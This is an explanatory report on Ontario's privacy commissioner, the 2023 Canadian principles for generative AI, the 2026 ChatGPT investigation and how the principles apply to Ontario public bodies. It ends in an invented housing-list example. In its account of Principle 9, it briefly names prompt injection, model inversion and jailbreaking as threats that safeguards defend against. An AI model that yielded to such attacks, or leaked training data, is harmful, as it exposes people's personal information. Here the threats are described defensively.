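# Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner and the 2023 Canadian Principles for Generative AI

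## What is Ontario's privacy commissioner, and how did it come to join the statement?

On 7 December 2023, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators jointly published *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (the 2023 Principles). The document contains nine principles for organizations that build, supply or use generative AI. It is not legally binding, though existing privacy statutes require much of what it recommends. The regulators included the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), which oversees how public bodies and health care providers in Canada's most populous province handle personal information.

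### The office and the limits of its authority

The commissioner is an officer of Ontario's legislature. The IPC explains in *Role and Mandate* that the Legislative Assembly appoints the commissioner, who reports to it and not to the government of the day. The office dates from 1987. Patricia Kosseim became commissioner in 2020 and led the office when the 2023 Principles came out.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario gets its role from four statutes. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) covers provincial institutions and universities, and a municipal counterpart (MFIPPA) covers local government. The Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) covers hospitals, doctors and others who hold health records. Part X of the Child, Youth and Family Services Act covers children's aid societies and similar services. *Information and Privacy Commissioner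 of Ontario*, a directory record from April 2026, also lists the Anti-Racism Act.

As an adjudicator, the office resolves appeals over access to government records and investigates privacy complaints. Its other work is advice, research and public education, which includes joint principles on AI. Staff keep the two roles separate. Christopher Parsons, who managed technology policy at the IPC, began a July 2023 talk to records managers, *Generative AI and the Future of Information Management*, by warning that nothing in it would bind the office's "quasi-judicial tribunal". The regulators included much the same caveat in the 2023 Principles.

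Which Canadian privacy regulator has authority depends mostly on who holds the information. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal regulator, explains the rules in *Summary of privacy laws in Canada* and *Provincial laws that may apply instead of PIPEDA*. PIPEDA, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, is the federal privacy law for businesses.

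| Who holds the information | Main privacy law | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Federal departments and agencies | Privacy Act | OPC |
| Most businesses in Ontario | PIPEDA | OPC |
| Most businesses operating within Alberta, British Columbia or Quebec | The province's own private-sector law | Provincial commissioner |
| Ontario ministries, universities and municipalities | FIPPA or MFIPPA | IPC |
| Ontario hospitals, doctors and other health providers | PHIPA | IPC |

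Ontario has never passed a general privacy law for business, so the IPC refers people with complaints about a shop or a bank to the federal commissioner, according to its *Access and Privacy in Private Sector Businesses*. Complaints about companies that train AI models also go to the federal commissioner. When the OPC investigated OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023, it worked with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, according to its annual report, *Trust, innovation, and protecting the fundamental right to privacy* (2024). Those are the three provinces with their own private-sector privacy laws, which very likely explains Ontario's absence. The IPC can influence AI developers indirectly, by examining a university or hospital that uses their products. The institution can then put pressure on its supplier.

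### Why generative AI worried privacy regulators in 2023

In the 2023 Principles, the regulators define generative AI as a kind of machine learning. Developers train a system on massive sets of information, often including personal information, and the system produces text, computer code, images, video or audio in response to a user's prompt. The output is probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

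The privacy problems start with the training data, which developers commonly collect by scraping, or automatically copying material from websites. In most countries, privacy law still protects personal information that anyone can read online, so a company can't assume it may train on a page just because the page is public. Parsons told the records managers that developers often scrape without consent, and that organizations therefore needed to ask whether the technology was lawful before adopting it.

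Information can also enter a model through prompts. An employee who pastes a file into a chatbot may be giving confidential information to the developer, which may use it to train the next version. Running the model behind the organization's own firewall doesn't fully solve this, because a model can memorize pieces of its training data. Parsons gave the example of an employee who asks an innocent question and gets back information they aren't authorized to see.

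Generative AI can also produce fluent but false outputs. If a false output concerns a real person, an Ontario public body has a legal problem as well as a practical one, because FIPPA requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate before using it. Parsons added that unless an institution records both the queries and the responses, it is hard to find out later what a decision maker relied on, a natural concern for an office that also hears freedom-of-information appeals.

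### Ontario's argument with its own government

The IPC was working on AI well before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2020 it co-sponsored an international resolution on accountability in AI. From 7 May to 4 June 2021, the Ontario government consulted the public on a Trustworthy AI Framework for its own use of AI, which gave the IPC a provincial proposal to comment on. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* page lists three draft commitments: "No AI in secret", "AI use Ontarians can trust" and "AI that serves all Ontarians".

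In *Consultation*, an open letter sent to the president of the Treasury Board on the consultation's closing day, Kosseim (2021) asked for a clearer scope, more specific commitments and firmer accountability. In the enclosed submission, *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government’s Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the IPC supported the commitments but thought them too general to achieve their purpose. The government had not defined AI or settled which ministries or programs the framework would cover. Public bodies in Ontario were already using AI to forecast emergency-room visits, watch students sitting remote exams and answer questions about grants, but the draft did not make clear which of these uses it covered.

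The IPC also wanted accountability to be a separate commitment, backed by a designated official for AI in each institution and a channel for whistleblowers. It asked the government to publish its risk assessments wherever feasible, and to repeat them when a system's purpose changed. It gave the example of facial recognition, where controls that suit a high-security facility may not suit general surveillance. Ten days later, the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) made its own submission, also titled *Consultation on Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021).

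The government promised to publish actions under each commitment that fall. Two years later, the provincial guidance was still in draft. On 8 June 2023, in a webinar for privacy professionals titled *Privacy Protection in the Generative AI Era*, Parsons listed eight transparency guidelines marked "alpha" and six principles for ethical use marked "beta".

By then, the IPC and the OHRC had issued the *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023) and the OHRC on AI technologies, dated 25 May 2023 and here called the May 2023 statement. They commended the 2021 framework as a foundation but objected that neither it nor its draft principles were binding. They urged the province to adopt binding, "robust and granular" rules for its public sector without delay, covering safety, privacy, accountability, transparency (including access to information) and human rights.

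The two bodies gave several reasons for acting quickly. AI systems often rely on huge amounts of personal information that may have been collected unlawfully. Even with de-identified data, a system can still treat some groups worse than others. They singled out generative AI for producing flawed or inaccurate content, and questioned how a government could answer for its use. There was also a gap in the law that only Ontario could fill, because neither the AI Act that the European Union was writing nor Bill C-27, then before the federal Parliament, would cover Ontario's public sector. Bill C-27 included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

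The IPC knew what it wanted the binding rules to do but was less sure what form they should take. In his webinar slides two weeks later, Parsons listed a framework, a ministerial directive, or legislation and regulation as options, and wrote that the IPC "currently lacks a strong position on the specific instrument".

### The international steps

The Roundtable of G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities issued the next statement, the *Statement on Generative AI*, at a meeting in Tokyo on 21 June 2023. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, took part for Canada, and Ontario was not a party to it. The regulators first said that current law already applies to generative AI, whatever new laws might follow. They then named three areas where a company needs legal authority to handle personal information: the data sets used to train and test a model, people's interactions with it, and the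 content it generates. They asked developers and providers to build privacy in from the design stage and to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written review of a project's privacy risks and how to reduce them.

In October the IPC co-sponsored the *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023). The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of privacy authorities from more than 130 countries, adopted it at its meeting in Bermuda. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, sponsored the resolution. The 19 co-sponsors also included the OPC, but no authority from any other Canadian province.

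The Assembly's resolution is longer and more demanding than the G7 statement. It allows developers to train on personal data only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after an impact assessment. Developers should also let outside auditors test their models for inaccuracy and bias. For Ontario, the more useful difference is probably the audience. The G7 regulators spoke mainly to the companies that make and supply the systems, while the Assembly applied almost every duty to "deployers" as well, the organizations that put a system to use. The public bodies that answer to the IPC are nearly always deployers.

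The law firm Deeth Williams Wall dates the IPC's announcement of its sponsorship to 31 October. The announcement, *IPC joins international regulators in support of resolutions on artificial intelligence*, also covered a resolution on AI in employment. In it, Kosseim called for "strong legal and ethical safeguards" and warned that generative AI could produce content that sustains unfair biases.

Canada's privacy regulators were already used to issuing documents together. In early October they had met in Québec City and passed joint resolutions on the privacy of young people and of workers, as the IPC reported in *Ontario joins Canadian privacy regulators in passing resolutions* (2023). They could therefore issue a joint text on generative AI without setting up a new process. Joining also let the IPC address developers as well as public bodies, in a document co-signed by regulators that, unlike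 the IPC, have power over developers. Parsons gave a related reason in a 2024 talk, *How Do we Ensure AI Innovation while Maintaining Privacy and Public Trust?*, saying that the regulators had recognized the need for a harmonized approach.

### The launch, and Ontario's part in the text

Dufresne announced the 2023 Principles on the morning of 7 December at the National Arts Centre in Ottawa, where the OPC was hosting a symposium on privacy and generative AI. The date suited an international audience because the Berlin Group, a working group on data protection in technology founded in 1983, was holding its 72nd meeting in the city that day and the next. In his opening speech, *Remarks at the Privacy and Generative AI Symposium 2023*, Dufresne compared generative AI to early commercial aviation and the principles to a preflight checklist, which lets passengers trust the aircraft. He went through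 the G7 statement and the Assembly's resolution, then introduced the new document and thanked his fellow Canadian regulators for taking part in the work.

No known published account identifies who drafted which passage. In its *High-Level Summary of the Privacy and Generative AI Symposium*, the OPC credits the drafting to the federal, provincial and territorial authorities as a group. In *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for the responsible development and use* (2023), the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta says that its own subject matter experts contributed. The IPC made no such claim for its staff. That doesn't show that they contributed less, since a press office may not have thought it worth mentioning.

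The one visible trace of Ontario in the text is in the introduction, where the regulators write that privacy authorities have been working with counterparts such as human rights commissioners to call for strong guardrails, so that AI systems are safe, privacy protective, transparent, accountable and "human rights affirming". Footnote 7 cites the May 2023 statement as the only example. The five qualities listed are also the ones that the IPC and the OHRC had wanted Ontario's rules to address, so whoever wrote the sentence almost certainly had the Ontario statement in mind. But the sentence is background, and it isn't evidence that Ontario shaped the nine principles themselves. Their overlap with the Assembly's resolution isn't evidence of that either, because the OPC also co-sponsored the resolution and both documents rest on privacy principles that are much older than generative AI.

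The news releases are better evidence of what each office cared about. The OPC's *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for responsible development and use* (2023) summarizes the document in five points: legal authority and consent, openness, explainable tools, safeguards, and limits on sharing information. Alberta and British Columbia used the same five. The IPC's *Ontario joins Canada’s privacy regulators to launch principles for the responsible development* (2023) has seven, because it lists consent separately and adds a point about taking reasonable steps to ensure that input and output data are accurate. The IPC also expanded the point about explainable tools to say that people should have an opportunity to see and correct the information about themselves.

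These additions fit the office's history. In its 2021 submission, the IPC had already argued that accuracy would need "a heightened role in the age of AI", and that people can hardly correct an inference inside a model that nobody can inspect. The IPC also routinely enforces rights of access and correction.

The offices also differed on vulnerable people. The OPC urged developers to consider the effect of their tools on "vulnerable groups, including children". The IPC wrote of "vulnerable and historically disadvantaged groups" and did not mention children. In her own comment, Kosseim spoke of systemic discrimination and Ontarians' human rights. The 2023 Principles cover both children and groups that have faced discrimination, so each office was choosing what to emphasize. Ontario's choice is what one would expect from a regulator that had spent the year working with a human rights commission.

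The IPC's summary of the guidance on labelling is more exact than the OPC's. The regulators ask organizations to identify AI output where it could have a significant impact on an individual or group. The IPC included that condition, while the OPC listed "labelling content created by generative AI" as a best practice without qualification.

Some of the other provincial commissioners raised local issues that day. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, named universities and the Alberta Machine Learning Institute among the organizations the principles were for. In British Columbia, Michael McEvoy joined the province's ombudsperson and human rights commissioner in a letter that morning to the ministry responsible for citizens' services, and pointed to the principles while the government was drafting its own AI guidelines (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia,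 2023). Kosseim did not name a ministry or a pending Ontario policy, and she did not repeat the demand for binding provincial rules that she and the OHRC had made in May.

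## What do the nine principles require?

Each of the nine principles has a short rule and a list of duties, which the regulators group by who must carry them out. Of the 67 duties, 24 apply to everyone, 17 to developers and providers, and 26 to organizations using generative AI, which include nearly all of Ontario's public bodies.

### The two roles

Developers and providers build or bring to market generative AI systems or foundation models (general-purpose models that other products run on). They decide how a system works, how to train and test it initially, and how people can use it. An organization using generative AI makes such a system part of its own work. The public may use the system directly, as with a chatbot for clients, or never see it, as with a tool that helps staff make decisions.

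An organization that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on its own data) counts as a user. The regulators don't explain this choice, but it follows from their definition of a developer. A hospital that adapts a model to its own discharge summaries did not pick the original training data or test the original model, so it could hardly document either. Users must still describe any personal information they used to refine a model, make sure it is accurate enough for the purpose, and check that it doesn't weaken the model's safeguards. An organization can also hold both roles, so a hospital that sold its adapted model to others would probably become a provider too.

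The regulators add in footnotes that many of the same considerations apply to most other kinds of AI, and that data brokers and individual users also play a part. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia includes these footnotes in its copy.

Before listing the principles, the regulators ask everyone to give particular attention to vulnerable groups. Developers should check that their training data does not reproduce old biases or introduce new ones, and users may need to review outputs more closely. The regulators see a higher risk of discrimination in administrative decisions, even when the process isn't fully automated, and in fields such as health care, policing and housing. They discuss children separately, noting that a child may be less able to notice or challenge a biased answer, or to foresee what could happen years later to the data they give away.

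### Authority and purpose

Principle 1, on legal authority and consent, requires everyone to know and document which legal authority lets them handle personal information, from training a system to shutting it down. If they rely on consent, it must be valid, meaningful and as specific as possible. Anyone who gets data from a supplier must ensure that the supplier collected it lawfully and may pass it on. In health care and similar settings, where consent may be inadequate, the regulators want a separate review of privacy and ethics under independent oversight.

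Under Principle 1, when a system produces information about an identifiable person, such as an inference, the regulators count this as a collection of personal information, which needs legal authority. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to go through an employee's emails, and it answers that she is probably pregnant. She never told her employer this, and it may be false, but the employer has now collected sensitive information about her. The employer's authority to hold the emails doesn't automatically cover what a model can infer from them.

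Principle 2 limits everyone to appropriate purposes. In many Canadian jurisdictions, that means purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances, while the standard in Quebec's law is a "serious and legitimate reason". Both the goal and the method must be legitimate. Developers should also use red-team testing, in which testers try to get around a system's protections, to find unintended harmful uses. They should then reduce the risk, for example with technical blocks or terms of use.

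Some purposes are off limits altogether. The regulators call these no-go zones, a term they take from federal guidance of 2018. They include profiling that may lead to discrimination contrary to human rights law, and uses of personal information that are likely to cause significant harm. Developers should not build systems for such purposes, and a user who discovers one should stop. The regulators expected that new no-go zones for generative AI might include:

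- creating content for malicious purposes, such as a deepfake that defeats an identity check or an intimate image of a real person without their consent;
- using chatbots to nudge people deliberately into revealing personal information they would otherwise have kept to themselves;
- generating and publishing false or defamatory information about someone.

The commissioners called these only potential zones. As of December 2023, there were no firm rulings on such practices in generative AI, and the commissioners had issued no policy positions on them. The list would not bind later investigations.

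In January 2026 the OPC began investigating Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after reports that people were using it to make sexualized images of real people on a huge scale. In the OPC's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), published on 11 June, Dufresne found that xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards. xAI accepted only some of his recommendations, and BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he considers the violation ongoing. Jasmine Samra, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that developers may remain accountable for misuse they could have foreseen. Her conclusion fits the 2023 Principles, in which the regulators asked developers to look for misuse before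 launch and guard against it.

Principle 3, on necessity and proportionality, applies mostly to users, who must show that they need the tool at all. Its one duty for everyone is to use anonymized, synthetic or de-identified data wherever the purpose doesn't require personal information.

### Openness, accountability and access

Principle 4 requires everyone to tell people what personal information they collect, use or disclose, and how, when and why. Developers should also publish documentation of their training data sets that covers the sources, the legal authority for collecting and using the data, any licence restrictions, and how they filtered or modified the data. They should warn customers about known failures, especially customers likely to use the system for decisions about people. A developer that trains on users' prompts has to tell those users.

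Under Principle 5, on accountability, an organization must be able to demonstrate that it complies with privacy law, and must assess the risks of a system to privacy and other rights. Developers are also expected to make outputs traceable and explainable, by giving a complete account of how the system works and a rationale for how it arrived at a given output. Few developers of large language models could supply that rationale. A developer who thinks the outputs can't be explained must say so, so that customers can decide whether the tool suits their purpose. Developers should also commission independent audits for accuracy, bias and legal compliance.

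Under Principle 6, on individual access, people should be able to see and correct the information an organization collected while they were using a system, which is ordinary privacy law. The regulators extend this to personal information contained in the model itself, particularly where it may appear in answers to prompts. For this they ask organizations to "develop processes", a milder wording that suggests they knew how difficult such access and correction would be.

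### Limits, accuracy and safeguards

Principle 7 limits the collection, use and disclosure of personal information to what a specific purpose requires. A developer can't justify collecting everything by citing a model's possible future uses. The limits also apply to information that anyone can read online. Where possible, developers should filter personal information out of a data set before training. All organizations need a retention schedule. They should delete information they no longer need, but keep it long enough for people to exercise their right of access.

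Under Principle 8, personal information must be as accurate, complete and up to date as its purpose requires. However, the regulators accept that "inaccuracies" meant to counter bias may be preferable to the original data. For example, if a data set correctly shows that a company almost never promoted women, a developer might add invented records of women who were promoted, so that a model doesn't learn to prefer men. Developers also need a way to update a model after learning that its training data was wrong, and should tell customers about limits such as a cut-off date.

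Principle 9 calls for safeguards that match the sensitivity of the information. The regulators name three threats: prompt injection, in which someone writes a prompt that gets past a model's filters or makes it do something unexpected; model inversion, which exposes personal information from the training data; and jailbreaking, which overrides a tool's privacy or security controls. Developers must also watch for misuse after launch and correct the system when they find it.

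### How binding is the document?

The regulators write "should" throughout, even for measures that privacy law already requires. They don't identify which measures those are, and the legal requirements vary with the organization and what it does. People clearly have a legal right to see their own information. Red-team tests and outside audits are harder to tie to a particular provision, and an organization that skipped them would not necessarily be breaking the law.

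A company could follow all nine principles and still lose a case, because the document doesn't cover every legal requirement or bind the regulators' later decisions.

Lawyers still took the principles seriously. The law firm McMillan called them "critical guidance" in *Developing, Offering and Using Generative AI Technologies* (2024). Mondaq's legal bulletin *Canadian privacy regulators weigh in on how to comply with privacy laws* predicted that the principles would influence later decisions and investigations even though they did not bind the regulators. Technology lawyer Charles Morgan thought the commissioners were "planting a stake" in AI regulation.

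Morgan's reading is partly right. The regulators insist that generative AI does not "occupy a space outside of current legislative frameworks". They published this while Parliament was still debating Bill C-27. IT Business' *Canadian privacy czars release principles for responsible development of AI* says the bill's AI rules probably would not take effect for several years. The regulators were therefore asserting authority over generative AI before anyone else could regulate it, but they relied on laws they already enforced and asked for no new powers. Much of the document, such as the duty to have a way of answering privacy complaints, would have been familiar to any privacy officer, though the passages on inferences and on information inside models went further.

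### The ChatGPT investigation

Mondaq's prediction has held up. On 6 May 2026, the federal, British Columbia, Quebec and Alberta regulators published the findings of their 2023 investigation of ChatGPT, in which Ontario took no part. The OPC's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) cites the 2023 Principles on appropriate purposes, openness, access and retention, and describes the passages on openness as "specific expectations arising from statutory requirements". However, all the violations the regulators found were of statutes rather than of the Principles themselves.

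The regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI would not let them inspect its systems, so they relied on its written answers, interviews with its employees and their own tests of the chatbot. They accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose but objected to the method. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, and OpenAI had not screened out social media or sites aimed at children. The regulators concluded that the data must have included medical details, political opinions and information about children, and that the collection was too broad.

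Several other findings correspond closely to the 2023 Principles. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had described its training data too vaguely for people to realize that an old forum post might be in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called ChatGPT a "black box", but the company had not made this clear enough to its users, as developers should under Principle 5. OpenAI had also never measured how accurate the two models were about people. The regulators came across press reports of false accusations of bribery and sexual harassment that ChatGPT had generated about real people. They treated these accusations as failures of accuracy and did not declare a no-go zone.

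The four regulators enforce different statutes and reached different outcomes, which the OPC's *Backgrounder* sets out.

| Regulator | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal (OPC) | Well-founded, conditionally resolved | OpenAI's new measures will significantly reduce the remaining risk |
| British Columbia | Well-founded, unresolved | Training on scraped data does not meet the province's consent rules |
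| Alberta | Well-founded, unresolved | Training on scraped data does not meet the province's consent rules |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy | OpenAI could not show that it had met the province's rules on notice and consent |

The regulators split mainly over consent. The OPC accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models, partly because a new filter masks names and other identifiers before training, and partly because more people now know how companies train AI. British Columbia and Alberta could not adopt this reasoning because their laws recognize unspoken consent mainly where a person voluntarily gave the organization the information for that purpose, or received notice and had a chance to refuse. Someone who posted on a forum years before ChatGPT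 existed meets neither condition. The two provinces concluded that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data, though they made no finding on its later models. A company that trains one model for the whole country therefore can't satisfy Principle 1 by following federal law alone.

OpenAI disputed the findings but had already retired both models, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the OPC's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). It made further commitments, including data exports that ordinary people can read and a warning about training for signed-out users before their first prompt. The last commitment was due in early November 2026, and OpenAI agreed to report every quarter until it had met them all.

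In *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, the law firm MLT Aikins calls the decision significant for any organization that develops, deploys or uses generative AI in Canada. The decision is only persuasive for Ontario's public bodies because the regulators applied private-sector laws.

### Objections and replies

In its defence, OpenAI objected in detail to several of these rules, although it was responding to charges under privacy statutes rather than to the 2023 Principles.

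OpenAI argued that people who post on the open internet expect less privacy, and cited an Alberta court ruling on search engines. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators agreed that the expectation may be weaker but denied that it disappears, especially when somebody else posted the information. They added that people had long known about search engines, while hardly anyone could have foreseen ChatGPT. This is a good answer for the early models, but it gets weaker with time, as the OPC's own decision on implied consent shows. As scraping becomes more common, people come to expect it, and a company can more easily claim that they agreed to it.

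On documentation, OpenAI said that listing its sources in detail would be a heavy burden and would do little for individuals. The OPC partly agreed, and required OpenAI to publish only a reasonably detailed overview of the main categories of content rather than name every source. The regulators had asked for more in 2023, when they wanted developers to publish the sources of their data sets and the legal authority for using them.

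The most serious objection to the duty to let people correct information inside a model is that correction may be technically impossible. ChatGPT's answers come from billions of numerical weights, not a database that someone could edit, and OpenAI has no record of which training data changed which weight. The regulators accepted that it might be "almost impossible" to guarantee that a known error never reappears, and that blocking the information might be the only alternative. They still found a violation, partly because OpenAI would not correct or block information unless it could verify that the information was about the person asking, which is difficult for anyone with a common name.

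OpenAI later began prompting its models to search the web for current information about a person who had asked for a correction. The OPC accepted this, together with the company's other measures, as an adequate way to correct ChatGPT's answers. In practice, the duty to correct a model now means correcting its answers. The 2023 wording allows this, because the regulators were already most concerned about information that might appear in outputs.

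The inference rule was tested less. The regulators treated ChatGPT's statements about people as disclosures by OpenAI, and did not address what its customers did with them. An organization still can't easily establish its authority to collect an inference before it knows what the model will infer. The 2023 Principles partly address this difficulty: users should make inferences only for purposes they have specified and disclosed, and only if they can check the results. This works for a tool that a housing office buys to assess applications, but less well for a general chatbot that produces an unrequested guess about someone's health.

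## What does the statement ask of public bodies that use generative AI?

The 2023 Principles are a single text for companies, governments and health care providers, with no chapter on the public sector. A ministry or city that buys a chatbot will find most of its duties under "organizations using generative AI" and must work out for itself which of those duties Ontario law already imposes. Ontario's public institutions did not get their own AI principles until January 2026, when the IPC and the OHRC issued them. Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) discusses those principles alongside the province's 2024 statute on digital security and AI, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act.

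### Whether to use a tool at all

Under Principle 3, a generative AI tool should be "more than simply potentially useful", and the organization should have evidence that it is necessary and likely to work. The organization should also check that the tool is reliable in all the circumstances where staff will use it, and consider whether a more privacy-protective technology could do the same job. These checks matter most where the tool may have a "significant impact" on people. That phrase has no specific legal definition, according to a footnote in the copy from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia.

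Ontario law applies a similar test to the information rather than the tool. The *Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (MFIPPA) allows an institution to collect personal information if a statute expressly authorizes the collection, if the institution uses the information for law enforcement, or if the collection is necessary to the proper administration of a lawfully authorized activity (Government of Ontario, 1990). FIPPA gives the same grounds in the same words (Government of Ontario, 1990).

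Consent doesn't authorize an Ontario public body to collect personal information, so adding an "I agree" box to a form can't make an unnecessary collection lawful. The guidance on valid consent in Principle 1, which is central for companies, is therefore of little use to public bodies at the point of collection. Consent matters later if the body wants to use the information for a new purpose, but the person must have agreed to the use of that particular information. The Ontario rule is probably better for the public, since somebody applying for a benefit can rarely refuse.

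Most public bodies rely on necessity. The leading case is the Ontario Court of Appeal's 2007 decision in *Cash Converters v. Oshawa*. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024), the institution must show that it needs each item or class of personal information. Information that would "merely be helpful" fails the test, and if the institution can achieve its purpose another way, it must do so.

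"Merely helpful" and "potentially useful" are nearly the same standard, but it matters that the first applies to the data collected and the second to the tool. In the complaint about AI exam-proctoring software at McMaster University, Kosseim accepted that the data were "technically necessary" under current law because the software could not work without them. By this reasoning, an institution can choose an intrusive tool and then justify collecting the data that tool requires. In-person exams were possible again by then, so a stricter reading of *Cash Converters* might have led to the opposite finding. Principle 3 avoids this problem by applying the test to the tool first, but it isn't binding.

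Principle 2 fits public bodies less well because its reasonable-person standard comes from private-sector law. Ontario's statutes instead require that the activity be lawfully authorized, and courts interpret a public body's general powers broadly, so an unwise project can still be authorized.

Under Principle 2, organizations should also use only tools that comply with privacy law, including in how the developer trained them. Four regulators took three years to investigate two of OpenAI's models, so a city has no practical way to verify this for a commercial model. The city can ask its supplier about training data and record the answer, but it can't do much more.

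### Decisions about people

The regulators want organizations to tell anyone affected by a decision whether a generative tool will be used in making it. The explanation should cover what the tool does, how it generally works, what safeguards exist, what the possible outcomes are and what the person can do about them. MFIPPA and FIPPA require notice only of the legal authority for collecting the information, the main purposes, and the contact details of someone who can answer questions, so a city could meet the statutory requirement without mentioning AI.

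The organization is accountable for its decision, whatever the AI system suggested. Ontario law puts this responsibility on the "head" of each institution. In a municipality, the head is the whole council unless it has designated one of its members or a committee. By default, elected councillors have the legal duty to see that staff use accurate personal information, even if the councillors have never seen the software. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario told McMaster University that hiring a supplier doesn't change an institution's accountability.

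People should have an effective way to challenge "any administrative or otherwise significant decision". On request, the organization should give them enough information to understand how it reached the decision, and it should let them ask for a human review. If the organization can't meaningfully explain the system's outputs, it should consider whether the use is appropriate. These duties cover nearly everything a public body decides about an individual, and they go well beyond the privacy statutes. MFIPPA lets people see their information, request corrections and appeal to the commissioner if the institution refuses, but it doesn't entitle them to have a human reconsider a decision about, for example, a housing benefit. Administrative law may require reasons or a fair hearing, but the IPC does not enforce it.

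When a person asks for the records behind a decision, the institution can also withhold advice or recommendations from an officer, employee or consultant, though not the reasons for a final discretionary decision. This exemption covers advice from people, so a city would have trouble using it to withhold a machine-produced score. A caseworker's note on that score might be exempt.

The regulators' warning about discrimination in administrative decisions matters most for public bodies, which make many such decisions. The sensitive fields the regulators list include policing, housing, education, criminal justice and immigration. Federal officials decide most immigration cases, but Ontario's school boards and police service boards come under MFIPPA.

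Ontario's privacy rules are weaker for policing than for other public work. The statutory duty to check accuracy does not apply to personal information that an institution collected for law enforcement, and the duty to give notice often doesn't either. MFIPPA defines law enforcement broadly enough to include an inspection that could lead to a penalty, so these exceptions may also cover a municipal bylaw officer. Principle 8 contains no such exception. Under the 2023 Principles, a police service that uses a model to summarize witness statements should check the summaries, whether or not the statute requires it.

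### Prompts, accuracy and records

The statement asks staff to use anonymized or de-identified information in prompts where they reasonably can, and to enter personal information only where they have authority. This mostly restates Ontario law. A public body may use personal information for the purpose for which it obtained the information, or for a consistent purpose. If the information came directly from the person, a consistent purpose is one they might reasonably have expected. Sending a prompt to an outside supplier is probably also a disclosure. The statutes allow disclosure to an agent who needs the record to do the institution's work, but this permission doesn't cover the supplier's own product development. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario found that McMaster's students would not have expected the software company to use their exam recordings to improve its product.

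The advice on keeping prompts fits public bodies badly. The regulators write that "unless otherwise required, prompts should not be retained," but Ontario law often requires public bodies to retain them. An institution that has used someone's personal information must keep it for a period set in regulations, so that the person has a chance to ask for it. An employee who clears a chatbot's history after working on a client's file may therefore be following the advice but breaking the statute. Elsewhere, the regulators ask for records good enough to answer access requests about decisions, and a public body should give that duty priority.

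Ontario changed its access rules in 2026 through Bill 97, a budget bill. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained*, the definition of a record now expressly includes data in any form, which makes it harder to argue that a saved prompt or output is not a record. The bill also extended the basic deadline for answering a request from 30 calendar days to 45 business days, so someone who wants to see what a model wrote about them may wait nine weeks or more.

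Principle 8 is more specific about accuracy than the duty in both statutes to take reasonable steps. Under this principle, organizations should study the weaknesses that a supplier discloses and, if it discloses none, consider whether to still use the tool. If the use concerns a particular group, they should also ensure that the training data represent that group properly. A city that licenses a finished model can't change the training data, so it can only test how well the model handles that group's files and reject the model if the results are poor.

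### Privacy impact assessments

The regulators recommended privacy impact assessments in 2023, before FIPPA required them. Ontario's Bill 194 added that requirement to FIPPA from 1 July 2025, along with rules on safeguards and breach reporting. Hicks Morley's *New FIPPA Privacy Requirements Take Effect for Ontario Public Sector Institutions* (2025) notes that the bill left out municipal institutions.

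Under FIPPA, a provincial institution must now write an assessment before it collects personal information. The assessment must state why the institution needs the information, what legal authority it has, where the information will come from, who will see it and how long it will be kept. It must also describe the safeguards, the risks to people if a breach occurs and the steps to reduce those risks. The institution has to take those steps, update the assessment before any significant change of purpose, and give the commissioner a copy on request. It must also report a breach that poses a real risk of significant harm. The 2023 Principles don't mention breach reporting.

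Bill 97 extends these duties to municipal institutions from 1 January 2027. Until then, MFIPPA does not require a city to complete a privacy impact assessment before launching an AI tool. The IPC updated its guide to the assessments on 13 August 2026 to help municipalities prepare, and Di Felice (2026) reports that the guide's general advice hardly changed.

In other ways, the statutory assessment is narrower than what the regulators recommended. They also suggested algorithmic impact assessments and wanted organizations to consider fundamental rights other than privacy. The statute's list does not cover bias, whether staff can explain the outputs, or whether the tool works.

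Institutions must do an assessment only when they plan to collect personal information. A ministry that runs its existing files through a model, for the same purpose as before, could say that it is collecting nothing new. Under the 2023 Principles, an inference about a person counts as a collection, so the ministry would need an assessment if the model made any. That reading makes sense, but both statutes require institutions to collect personal information directly from the person unless an exception applies. An inference comes from a model, and the regulators don't explain which exception a public body should use.

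### An invented example: a city's housing list

Port Ellery and all its figures are invented. The city runs a waiting list for subsidized housing and receives about 300 applications a month, many with medical letters or accounts of violence at home. In December 2026 it is considering a generative tool that, starting in the spring, would summarize each application and suggest a priority from 1 to 5.

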